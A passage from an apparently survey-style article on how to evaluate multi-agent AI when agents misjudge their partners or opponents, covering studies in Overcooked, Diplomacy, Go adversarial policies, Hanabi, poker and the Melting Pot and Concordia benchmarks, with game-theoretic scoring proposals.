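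The second experiment required one particular cooperative equilibrium. The prompt described it and told each agent to expect that its co-player might well follow it. The method that simulated replies now scored at least 99.5% in each of the five games, while the other two methods scored 0% in all of them. When the agents had to learn their own payoffs from noisy observations, the simulating method scored between 73% and 79%, and the others scored at most 15%.

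These results show that planning ahead helps a model follow a cooperative pattern when it has been told what to expect. They provide little evidence about how agents recover from false beliefs, because the list contained the right strategy, the prompt supplied favourable expectations, and both players were copies of one model with the same information. Kang fairly describes the second experiment as a test of whether agents can carry out a given plan once they have the right beliefs. Agents from different developers might have different lists and expectations, as in Clifton's example.

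### Why convergence doesn't settle the score

Theorems of this kind establish that play approaches some equilibrium, but not which one. In the three-agent game, two agents that both expect A will use A, see A and become more confident in that expectation. The same happens with B. Both pairs end up with correct predictions, but one pair earns 4 a round and the other earns 3.

When the agents' starting beliefs conflict, even their confidence in those beliefs can decide the result. Suppose two agents use fictitious play and keep their current choice in a tie. The first starts as if it had seen its partner use A nine times and B once. The second starts as if it had seen A once and B nine times. For three rounds, the first uses A, the second uses B, and they earn nothing. The second agent then changes to C, and in round 19 to A. From then on, both use A and earn 4.

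If the second agent starts with twice as much imaginary evidence (two As and eighteen Bs), it still expects A 10% of the time, but new observations change that expectation more slowly. This time the first agent switches, to C in round 5 and to B in round 28, and from then on both earn 3. An evaluator who had watched only the first pair would expect agents with these beliefs to settle on A, and would overestimate the second pair's earnings by a third.

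Learning may also come too late. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem describes what happens eventually, and the agents' mistakes lower their payoffs in the meantime. The first pair loses a few rounds of payoff before it coordinates. Clifton's target loses 10 in its first encounter, and if the harm is severe enough, it may have no second encounter in which to use what it learned.

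## How much is lost when co-players do not behave as assumed?

In the three-agent game, a false belief left an agent with a payoff of 0.4 when it could have had 2.7, but the payoffs in that example were invented. Researchers have measured such losses in cooking games, Diplomacy, Go, Hanabi and the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Some false beliefs had almost no effect on performance, while others made a superhuman program lose nearly every game.

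### Cooking with someone who isn't a copy

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, serve it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns both cooks 20 points.

They expected a partner's mistakes in a cooperative game to do more harm than an opponent's mistakes in a competitive one, and gave a tiny example of each. In the competitive example, an agent that expects perfect play chooses a move worth 3, and gets 7 when its opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative example, the agent chooses a move worth 8 if its partner responds well, but the partner makes a mistake and the agent gets 1, the worst result in the game.

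To test this, they recorded between 12 and 17 usable games between people in each of five kitchens. They split the recordings into two halves and trained a program to imitate the players in each half. One imitator served as a training partner. The other, the "proxy human", stood in for a person in the tests. They compared four kinds of agent:

- a self-play agent, trained with copies of itself;
- a population-trained agent, from a group of three that practised together while altered copies of the best replaced the worst;
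- a human-aware agent, trained with the first imitator;
- a reference agent, trained with the proxy human itself, which showed what an agent could achieve with a correct model of its partner.

The self-play and population-trained agents did very well with copies of themselves. With the proxy human, they struggled to match even a program that only imitated people. The human-aware agent did better than these two agents but not as well as the reference agent. Part of the drop came from the proxy human's clumsy cooking, which would have kept any partner from earning a perfect score. But the reference agent had the same partner and did far better than the self-play agent, so clumsiness can't explain the whole drop.

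In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent had learned to use only one of them, so it stood waiting for soup from that pot while its human partner filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents acted as if everyone would move around it in a particular direction at each stage of the work, and they kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online, and each played with one type of agent. The human-aware agent earned more than the other two in three kitchens and about as much as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall lead was statistically significant but smaller than with the proxy human, perhaps because people learn an agent's habits and work around them. The significance of its lead over the self-play agent also depends on which games are counted. The researchers had excluded 41 games, some because the recordings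 were broken and others because the person seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooking. When they included the uncooperative games, the lead over the population-trained agent remained significant, but the lead over the self-play agent narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

A model of the partner can also do harm if the agent relies on it too much. In two of the kitchens, a program planned its moves by predicting its partner's. It did well when its predictions came from an exact copy of its partner, the proxy human. When they came from the other imitator, which had learned from the same kind of players, the two cooks often got stuck in a loop and earned little or nothing. Neither cook ever acted at random in this test, so nothing broke the loop.

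The human-aware agent may have done better simply because its training partner was erratic and exposed it to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, since the population-trained agent had also trained with a range of partners and still did badly. But a population of three similar agents offers little variety, and later work suggests that variety helps. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only CoMeDi, an agent trained on deliberately different conventions, beat people's average score with an expert human partner (p = 0.045).

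Training an agent with varied partners helps only if they differ in the ways that matter. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and so carries only tomatoes to the pot. The AI partner was trained by fictitious co-play, in which an agent learns by playing with a population of self-play agents. It ignored the person's preference and added onions, and the mixed soup was worth nothing. Its training partners could differ in skill and habits, but none preferred particular ingredients.

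### Superhuman with two players, ordinary with seven

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling 18 of them. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) studied the version without negotiation, where players can communicate only through their moves. Players have to form temporary alliances to make progress. One player's unit can support another's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly, so players need conventions about who attacks, who supports and where.

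DORA, a program trained by self-play with no human data, played 26 games against top human players in a two-player version of the game, France against Austria. The humans could practise against DORA first. It averaged 78% of the points after a correction for luck.

In the seven-player game, the players' scores add up to 100%, so the average is 14.3%. The researchers placed one copy of a program among six copies of another. They compared DORA with two other programs. One was SearchBot, an earlier program based on human games. The other started from human games, improved through self-play and kept drawing its candidate moves from a model of human play.

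| One copy of | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six human-based self-play programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SearchBot** | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| **DORA** | 11.0% | 3.2% or 7.5% (separate training runs) | 2.2% |
| **Human-based self-play program** | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

SearchBot got only 1.1% when it played among six DORAs, but DORA among six SearchBots got no more than 14.3%, which is an equal share for seven players. A simple difference in strength doesn't explain both results. Each program seems to do well only where the others share its conventions. Even two DORAs from separate training runs did badly when they played together, as separately trained Hanabi agents do. Diplomacy is zero-sum, but the guarantee that made DORA's choice of equilibrium harmless in the two-player version does not hold with seven players.

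### Staying close to human play

In their next paper, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the researchers kept self-play but penalised moves that people rarely make. They first trained a network to imitate human games. Let $\tau(a)$ be the probability that it gives to move $a$. During self-play, a player with strategy $\pi$ maximises

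$$u(\pi)-\lambda\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}.$$

The first term is the expected score. The sum measures how far the player's strategy is from the human one and is zero when they are identical. The number $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If $Q(a)$ is the expected score of move $a$, the best strategy is

$$\pi(a)\propto\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

Suppose people choose one attack 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. If both are equally good, the program keeps the 90–10 split, so it follows human convention where the choice is arbitrary. If the rarer attack is worth two percentage points more, the program uses it 12% of the time when $\lambda$ is 0.1, 45% when $\lambda$ is 0.01, and practically always when $\lambda$ is 0.0001. The penalty therefore keeps the program close to human habits unless they are much worse than the alternatives.

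The resulting program, Diplodocus, assumes that the other players have a range of $\lambda$ values, some of them high, but uses a very low value for its own moves after the first turn. It therefore predicts fairly human behaviour from others while playing to win itself.

Bakhtin and colleagues ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program, and the people did not know which player was the program. Two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27% and 26%, the highest of any player with more than two games. A program trained to exploit a model that imitates human play averaged 23%, and DORA averaged 13%. DORA ranked 32nd among the 43 participants who played at least five games.

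With 50 games per program, the standard errors are 3 or 4 points. The researchers acknowledge that the results don't prove Diplodocus is better than the best people or the program that averaged 23%. Diplodocus's lead over DORA is much more secure, at nearly three times the standard error. DORA lost the superhuman advantage it had with two players because of its unfamiliar conventions, but its 13% was still close to the 14.3% of an average player.

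Another program began with networks trained on human games, but its moves drifted away from human ones as it learned by self-play without a penalty for departing from human play. In a test among a mixed group of programs, its average score was 15%, compared with 28% and 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus. The penalty may therefore have been important in the driving study too.

### Strong Go programs and a weak opponent

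Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so an equilibrium strategy would be safe against any opponent. An idealised form of self-play leads to such a strategy, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that real training can fall far short of that ideal.

Researchers trained an adversary solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its moves but had no access to its internal weights, and KataGo didn't learn during the attack. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, yet it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. When KataGo searched 10 million positions before each move, the adversary still won 72% of games.

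The adversary is a weak player that beats KataGo by provoking serious blunders. KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs, who beat the adversary. An ordinary rating would put KataGo near the top of this group and the adversary at the bottom.

The adversary's win rate also sets a minimum for KataGo's exploitability. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players take each colour equally often, the value of the game is 0.5. KataGo won less than 3% of the games, so its exploitability was at least 0.47 out of a possible 0.5. An evaluator whose payoff table contained only ordinary Go programs would have missed this, because KataGo could have had a deviation gain of zero in a table without the adversary.

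The adversary's method also works for opponents who haven't trained for weeks against a frozen copy. Human experts learned to beat the programs with it without computer help, and it worked on other superhuman programs that the adversary had not trained against. KataGo's strength against ordinary opponents was real, but it wasn't evidence of how the program would do against unusual ones.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. In one, KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to its training, and the updated program never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary further against the updated program, using only 8% of the computing power spent on the defence, and the adversary's win rate rose to 92%.

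Their second defence alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds. The final program beat nearly all the earlier adversaries, but two new adversaries won 90% and 81% of their games against it. More search helped the program, although the stronger of the two still won 42% of games when the program examined 65,536 positions per move. For the third defence, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, but related attacks still beat it. They suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that only faces opponents that play as it does may never discover certain mistakes.

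The defences made attacks harder, but each program learned to beat particular adversaries without learning to counter the attack in general. People can easily handle variants of the attack once they know the idea behind it.

DORA had a similar weakness. In the two-player Diplomacy game where it beat top humans, a program trained to exploit it won 90.5% of the time. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026), a study of a digital card game, found agents that were closely matched head to head but 28 percentage points apart against programs trained to exploit them. The study trained only one exploiter per defence, so luck in training may explain part of the difference.

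### When people misjudge the program

People also make assumptions about their AI partners. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) studied this in Hanabi using the same measure as Fukushima and Puphal, which is the difference between the failure rate predicted from the literal evidence and the actual failure rate.

When people played with people, the difference was 26.2 percentage points. Caution alone could not explain how well they chose. If they had always played the card that looked safest on the literal evidence, 15.6% of those plays would have failed, but only 5.3% of their actual plays did. The players used hanab.live, a website whose community publishes its conventions, so casual players might rely less on conventions.

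When people played with programs, the difference was 16.4 points, based on about 2,000 older games in which the computer randomly assigned each person one of three partners. Full and Intentional chose hints to prompt particular actions, while Outer gave informative hints without that aim. People took similar risks with all three, playing cards that had a 38% to 41% chance of failure on the literal evidence. With Outer, 34.4% of their plays failed, compared with 14.4% with the better of the other two.

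A natural explanation is that people read an intention into Outer's hints that wasn't there. They took about the same literal risks with Outer as with the others, as if they trusted its hints equally. But this isn't proof, because they might have noticed that the hints were less useful and gambled anyway. Two participants accounted for 53% of the plays, though the contrast with Outer remained when the researchers compared each person's games with different partners.

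Tests between programs would not have revealed the problem. In games that Fukushima and colleagues simulated between rule-based programs, the difference was −0.6 points. This was mainly because those programs seldom played a card unless the literal evidence showed it was safe, so a partner's intentions had little effect on their play.

The score also may not measure everything people care about in a partner. Fukushima and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Siu and colleagues in which people preferred rule-based Hanabi partners to ones trained by reinforcement learning, although the two kinds earned similar scores.

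Testing every new agent with people is slow and expensive, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built programs to stand in for human partners in Hanabi. They trained the programs to imitate the players in more than 147,000 games from hanab.live, then improved them by self-play with a penalty for departing from human behaviour, much as in Diplodocus. Developers can download 3,079 of the games but not the programs. To get a score, they must register an experiment in advance and have their agent play 1,000 games with the programs online, which makes it harder to tune an agent to the test.

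The best programs average about 24.6 out of 25 when playing with copies of themselves, so self-play scores can hardly improve. Dizdarević and colleagues also tested several existing methods with the artificial partners, including off-belief learning, fictitious co-play and an agent based on the language model DeepSeek-R1. They concluded that all of them still have considerable difficulty working with human-like partners.

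The challenge replaces an agent's assumptions about people with the evaluator's. All the training games follow the H-Group conventions. The researchers point out that H-Group is a large collection of techniques, which players mix according to their skill, so the partners don't represent a single style. Still, a high score would show that an agent can work with players from this community, and would be weaker evidence that it can work with someone who learned Hanabi casually at home.

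### When a false belief does no harm

In the three-agent game, an agent that believed 90% of partners used A lost nothing if only 70% did, because A was the best choice either way. The same can happen with language models.

In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) measured a language model's beliefs and choices separately. The model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, played an iterated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The researchers showed the model the previous ten rounds and told it that the game had a 70% chance of continuing after each round, though every game lasted 30 rounds.

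The model faced five kinds of opponent, for 50 games each. Two never changed their choice, and a third chose at random. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the model's previous move. Grim cooperates until the model defects once, then defects forever. The researchers interrupted the model's written reasoning after each sentence and asked it two multiple-choice questions, one about the type of opponent and one about what to do. They read the answers from the probabilities the model gave to each option.

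| Opponent | Correct identification after reasoning | Probability of best action before reasoning | Probability of best action after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Always defects | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Random | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Grim | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.35 |

When the opponent played randomly, the model identified its type only slightly more often than the one in five expected by chance, yet it usually chose the best action, which was to defect. Defecting against this opponent earns 5 or 1 with equal probability, for an average of 3, while cooperating averages 1.5. Defecting is also the best response to an opponent that always cooperates and to one that always defects, so the model could confuse these three types without losing any payoff.

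The same confusion greatly reduces a player's payoff against tit-for-tat. If each round has a 70% chance of being followed by another, a player who always cooperates expects a total of 3/0.3 = 10. One who always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of about 7.3. Even after both players have started defecting, a player does better by returning to cooperation. That player gets 0 instead of 1 in the next round, but then both cooperate, and the expected total is 7 instead of 3.3.

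A model that mistakes a tit-for-tat player for one that always defects has no reason to cooperate. Its own defections then make tit-for-tat defect too, and after ten rounds the record it sees is exactly what a permanent defector would produce. The false belief thus produces evidence that supports it, as with the two agents stuck on B. In the experiment, the average probability that the model gave to tit-for-tat fell from 0.56 in the first ten rounds to 0.43 in the last ten, and its probability of defecting rose from 0.55 to 0.73. More reasoning didn't help. In 94.6% of the rounds where the model ended with the wrong answer about tit-for-tat, it had reached the right one earlier in its reasoning and then abandoned it.

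The model loses more against grim than against the random opponent, although the two results look equally harmless. Once the model has defected, grim never cooperates again, so defecting is the best action in every later round. The model can therefore choose correctly in all of those rounds, even though its own mistake created the situation. A player who always cooperates with grim can expect a payoff of 10, and one who defects from the start can expect 7.3. An evaluator who scored each action separately would miss this loss of 2.7.

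The model did well against the random opponent because it tends to defect under uncertainty, and defecting happens to be the right choice against that opponent. Coordination games often have no such safe default. In Bach or Stravinsky, for example, a player earns nothing from either choice if the partner makes the other one.

The study tested one fairly small model against opponents that never adapt. It didn't change the model's beliefs directly to see whether its actions followed, so the evidence linking them is mostly correlational. Some of the wrong identifications weren't reasoning errors, because the grim strategy behaves exactly like permanent cooperation until someone defects.

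## How can an evaluation allow for wrong beliefs about co-players?

An evaluator can't remove every false belief about co-players, but can design the test so that a false belief does less damage. Four designs can do this, and each has drawbacks.

| Design | What it assumes about co-players | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case testing | They do as much harm as they can | Building a strong opponent for every agent | Results with weak opponents and willing partners |
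| Partial trust in a model | They follow the model a stated share of the time | Building the model and solving a modified game | Whether that share is right |
| Held-out partners | They resemble partners that the evaluator built and kept away from developers | Designing a varied population | Kinds of partner that nobody thought of |
| A set of scores | They could be any of several kinds | No single ranking | How likely each kind is |

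### Testing against the worst opponent

Exploitability, an agent's loss against the opponent that exploits it best, doesn't depend on beliefs about the real opponents. But calculating it exactly requires working through the whole game. Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with no betting limit, has about $10^{160}$ decision points, so evaluators look for a strong exploiter instead of the strongest one.

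*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) tests poker programs with a search called local best response. The search can query the program's strategy, so it uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely the program is to hold each of the 1,326 possible hands. It then picks the action that would earn the most if both players only matched bets from then on. Any opponent could play this way, so the program's exploitability is at least as large as the search's winnings.

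The top three programs in a 2016 poker competition finished within 0.024 big blinds per hand of one another in their matches (the big blind is a forced bet at the start of a hand). Lisý and Bowling used local best response to test the programs in second and third place, along with some older ones. It won several big blinds per hand from the competition programs, while a player who folds every hand loses only 0.75. This weakness was not visible in the programs' close matches against one another.

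In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained the exploiter by combining reinforcement learning with search, a method that requires no special knowledge of poker. They compared this method with local best response on simple poker strategies whose true exploitability they could calculate.

| Strategy under test | Share of the true loss found by the trained exploiter | Share found by local best response |
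|---|---|---|
| Always call | 69% | 99% |
| Choose at random | 99% | 65% |

Each method underestimated the loss by about a third on one of these very weak strategies. An evaluator could run both and keep the larger estimate, but both might miss the same weakness in a more sophisticated program.

A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a player is hard to exploit. When Lisý and Bowling let their search only fold or call, it won nothing from a player who always calls, although that player's exploitability is about 50 big blinds per hand. With larger bets allowed in every round, the search won 34 big blinds per hand because it bet everything too early. It won 49 when the larger bets were allowed only in the last two rounds. Similarly, in Go, the updated KataGo never lost to the original adversary but lost most of its games after the adversary had trained further.

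Exploitability can also hide large differences in strength. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one fatal weakness is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training an exploiter needs, which would distinguish the two programs.

Low exploitability doesn't guarantee high winnings against weak opponents. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, tested a near-equilibrium poker program against a weak one called A60. The near-equilibrium program won 93 millibets (thousandths of a small bet) per hand, while a strategy designed to beat A60 won 2,170.

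Playing safe can waste most of the available payoff when partners are willing to cooperate. In the three-agent game, a player who uses A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6 gets at least 1.6 whatever the partner does. But if the partner always uses A, this player still gets only 1.6, while one who always uses A gets 4. A player who always uses A does worst with a partner that uses B, and that partner gets nothing itself. A worst-case test therefore prepares the agent for a partner that harms itself, on purpose or by mistake.

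### Trusting a model part of the time

Johanson and colleagues looked for a compromise between trusting a model of the opponent completely and ignoring it. Suppose a player has studied an opponent's old program and expects the new version to play 75% of hands in the same way. The player can prepare for an opponent who follows the model $\sigma_{\text{fix}}$ with probability $p=0.75$ and is otherwise free to do as much harm as possible. In a two-player zero-sum game, the player's best strategy, called a restricted Nash response, solves

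$$\max_{\sigma_1}\left[p\,u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_{\text{fix}})+(1-p)\min_{\sigma_2}u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)\right].$$

The strategy is an ordinary best response to the model if $p$ is 1, and an equilibrium strategy if $p$ is 0. For any $p$ above 0, no strategy with the same or lower exploitability wins more against the model. If one did, it would raise the first term without lowering the second, so the original strategy wouldn't have maximized the objective.

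Rock-paper-scissors shows how the response changes with $p$. Suppose the model opponent throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1.

| Trust in the model, $p$ | Restricted Nash response | Average win against the model | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Each throw equally often | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | Paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
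| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

The middle response keeps two thirds of the possible winnings with one third of the risk. Plotted against exploitability, winnings rise steeply at first and then flatten. Johanson and colleagues found the same shape in poker, so a player can become much harder to exploit by giving up a small part of the winnings.

They modeled seven programs for heads-up limit hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed, typically using 5 million observed hands for each. For each model they calculated a best response and a restricted Nash response, choosing $p$ so that the restricted Nash response had an exploitability of about 100 millibets per hand. The table gives the winnings for three of the seven. The averages, calculated from their results, cover the other six programs and the near-equilibrium program.

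| Target program | Best response against target | Best response against the others | Restricted response against target | Restricted response against the others | Near-equilibrium program against target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −167 | 85 | 37 | 36 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −472 | 582 | 7 | 93 |
| S1399 | 118 | −30 | 112 | 50 | 68 |

On average, each best response lost to the opponents it wasn't designed for. The restricted responses beat their targets by more than the near-equilibrium program did, and on average they also won against the other opponents. But they won less against those others than the near-equilibrium program, which averaged between 51 and 59.

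Even a small error in the model reduced the ordinary best response's winnings. S1239 and S1399 came from the same method and differed only in computing time. A best response to S1399 won 75 from S1239, while a best response to S1239 won 106. The restricted response to S1399 won 105 from S1239, and the restricted response to S1239 won 111.

Johanson and colleagues also built a player that chose among four restricted responses as a match went on. It won more than the near-equilibrium program did against two competition programs that it had no models of. A player that chose among four ordinary best responses did poorly against the same two programs.

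The limit of 100 millibets isn't a firm guarantee, because Johanson and colleagues measured it in a simplified game that treats many different hands as the same. Lisý and Bowling later tested programs in no-limit poker and traced a large part of the programs' exploitability to this kind of simplification.

An evaluator could use the same formula to score existing agents. In the three-agent game, suppose the model predicts that 90% of partners use A and 10% use B. A earns 3.6 on average with these partners and 0 with its worst partner, while C earns 2.9 with these partners and 1 with its worst. A then scores higher only if the evaluator's trust in the model is above about 59%. But the formula still treats unpredictable partners as if they were trying to minimize the agent's score, and the evaluator can't determine from the game how much trust the model deserves.

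### A target class and a safety level

Powers and Shoham's *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* replaces the single model with a class of target opponents. It sets three requirements that a learning agent must very probably meet after enough rounds of a repeated game. Against the target class, the agent's payoff must come close to that of a best response. Against any other opponent, it must come close to the amount the agent can guarantee itself. With a copy of itself, the agent must come close to its lowest payoff among the equilibria that no other equilibrium improves on for everyone.

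In the three-agent game, suppose the target class consists of partners that never change their mix of agents. A learner must then score about 2.7 with a partner that uses A 10% of the time and B otherwise, 1.6 with partners outside the class, and 4 with a copy of itself. The last requirement selects an equilibrium, because all-A meets it and all-B does not.

The evaluator chooses the target class, and a narrow class can let a poor agent pass. In Powers and Shoham's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Always defecting is the best response to every opponent that never changes its mix of actions. Against tit-for-tat, it earns 1 per round, the amount a player can guarantee itself. It also earns 1 against a copy of itself, which is the payoff in the only equilibrium of the single-round game. Always defecting therefore meets all three requirements,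 even though cooperating with tit-for-tat would earn 3 per round. *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning* (2010) considers opponents with limited memory, including tit-for-tat.

Powers and Shoham designed an algorithm that meets the standard for opponents that never change, then tested it in many repeated games against about ten other strategies. It earned the highest average payoff against every opponent except itself. They ran 200,000 rounds but compared payoffs only over the last 20,000, so losses during early learning didn't count. An evaluator would need to include the early rounds for any agent whose first mistakes could lead to large losses, such as the target of a threat.

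### Testing with partners that developers haven't seen

Cross-play tests an agent with unfamiliar partners, but those partners usually come from the same training method. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a more varied set of partners. Developers can train their agents in any of 21 simulated games, but not with the bots that the agents will meet in the tests. Each of the about 85 test scenarios combines a game with a group of bots.

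The designers started from the behaviour they wanted, such as cleaning a shared river only if others do. They trained bots by rewarding the relevant actions, and sometimes used simple code to switch between learned behaviours. They then watched each candidate for 10 to 30 games and rejected those that didn't behave as intended.

The number of bots in a scenario also varies. A carmaker, for example, may not know whether its self-driving cars will make up a small minority of traffic or most of it. Some scenarios therefore place a few tested agents among many bots, and others do the reverse. Another test fills every position with copies of one agent, which shows what would happen if everyone behaved like it.

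Leibo and colleagues tested agents trained with three learning methods. They trained one version of each agent on its own reward and another, "prosocial" version on the group's average reward. In games based on the stag hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, the two versions had similar self-play scores for two of the methods. With the bots, the prosocial agents did much worse, because they had learned only to cooperate and the bots took advantage of them. But in the river game, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random play.

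The ranking also depends on whose payoff counts. The prosocial agents generally scored lower, but the bots they met usually earned more. Leibo and colleagues recommend measuring how agents affect the bots' payoffs before using the agents in practice, because harm to the bots may be a sign of future harm to people.

To estimate the highest possible scores, they trained exploiters directly on the test scenarios. In some games, the exploiters did worse than agents that had never met the bots in those scenarios. Some bots were so strong that the exploiters had trouble learning against them, whereas the other agents had trained in self-play, starting against equally inexperienced opponents. An evaluator who took the exploiters' scores as the maximum in these games would have underestimated it.

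### The Concordia contest

Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to language-model agents in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. They report on a 2024 contest in which 25 teams submitted agents for five kinds of text-based scenario, including haggling over fruit, organising a strike and negotiating an alliance between villages. Every agent used the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the teams' entries differed only in the code around it. The organisers wrote the other characters, basing them on patterns such as naive altruism, stubbornness and conditional cooperation.

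In 14 scenarios that the teams hadn't seen, the agents scored 0.426 on average, on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). Only five did significantly better than a baseline called the "rational agent". Several teams said that their agents had scored much higher in the practice scenarios, which suggests that the agents had adapted too closely to those scenarios. The model also sometimes produced irrelevant text, so some of the low scores may reflect its general limitations more than poor cooperation.

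The five agents with the highest Elo ratings then played one another and the baseline in a final. The agent that had been fourth won, and the leader of the first stage had the lowest rating. That leader had been only 24 points ahead of the eventual winner, which on the usual Elo scale means beating it 53% of the time, but finished the final 128 points behind it. Smith and colleagues report no margins of error for these ratings, so chance may explain part of the reversal, but the change of partners is also a plausible cause.

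The method of combining results also affected the rankings. In the first stage, the eventual winner ranked between second and thirteenth depending on the method. In the final, all methods agreed on the top three, but the former leader came fourth under three voting rules and sixth under Elo.

### Who decides that the partners are representative?

In Melting Pot and Concordia, the designers chose which kinds of behaviour an agent would face. They covered many kinds, but they didn't measure how often an agent would meet each one in use. The Concordia organisers also deliberately chose mostly scenarios in which an agent does well only by cooperating. A high Concordia score therefore shows that an agent can find and use opportunities to cooperate, but it is weaker evidence of how the agent behaves where cheating pays.

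An evaluator with records of real encounters can train partners to imitate the players in them, as Dizdarević and colleagues did for Hanabi. If there are no records, rival developers can supply partners, as they did in the Concordia final. Neither source is neutral, because the records come from past users of one service and the contest entries come from people trying to win.

Hiding the test partners stops developers from training their agents on them, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether the partners are realistic. An evaluator could publish the partners after each round of testing, but would then have to design a new population for the next. The evaluator also needs to publish the weight given to each scenario, since Leibo and colleagues note that their ranking depends on these weights.

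### Reporting how the score changes

If nobody knows which partners are typical, an evaluator can report a separate score for each type of partner, as the payoff table of the three-agent game already does. The evaluator can also give the range of scores over the game's equilibria and show which agent is best under different beliefs about partners.

The next table does this for the three-agent game, where $p$ is the share of partners that use A and the rest use B.

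| | Range of scores over the five equilibria | Best choice when $p$ is | Largest loss compared with the best choice, at any $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 to 4 | above 2/3 | 3 |
| **B** | 0 to 3 | below 1/4 | 4 |
| **C** | 1.4 to 3 | between 1/4 and 2/3 | 1 |

The last two columns are more useful to a buyer than the first, because the ranges in the first overlap too much to determine which agent to choose. With the last two, a buyer who believes that $p$ is between 40% and 60% can choose C without a more precise estimate.

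These limits assume that no partner uses C. If some do, and the rest split equally between A and B, then B becomes the best choice once more than half of all partners use C, because two copies of C do badly together. Advice to use C will therefore become wrong if enough buyers follow it, so the evaluator should state how common C can become before the recommendation changes.

### Predictions that allow for mistakes

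Evaluators can also narrow the range of plausible co-players without assuming that those co-players are perfectly rational. In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose better options more often but sometimes make mistakes. The usual example is the logit formula with a fixed temperature. *M Equilibrium* (Goeree and Louis, 2018) illustrates it with this game.

| | Column: Left | Column: Right |
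|---|---|---|
| **Row: Up** | 1, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Row: Down** | 4, 5 | 3, 8 |

Down is always better for Row and Right is always better for Column, so the only Nash equilibrium is (Down, Right). In the quantal response equilibrium at a temperature of 1, Row chooses Up 24% of the time and Column chooses Left 7% of the time.

To find those figures, each player has to know exactly how often the other makes mistakes. Goeree and Louis consider this unrealistic, because players who make mistakes are unlikely to solve such equations or to hold identical beliefs. They propose M equilibrium, which has two weaker conditions. First, a player chooses one option more often than another if it expects the first to have a higher payoff. Second, the player's beliefs about the others may be wrong, as long as they rank its options in the same order as the others' actual behaviour would.

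The result is a set of possible behaviours and a set of beliefs that support them. In the game above, M equilibrium predicts only that Down is more common than Up and Right more common than Left, whatever the players believe about each other.

If both players behave alike, the three-agent game has four M equilibria. A is the most common choice in one, B in another and C in the remaining two. When A is the most common choice, it scores between 2 and 4, so the 4 it gets in the all-A equilibrium is the most optimistic figure. C is never the most common choice in a pure Nash equilibrium, but it can be when players make mistakes. When it is, it always leads the next best agent by less than a third of a point.

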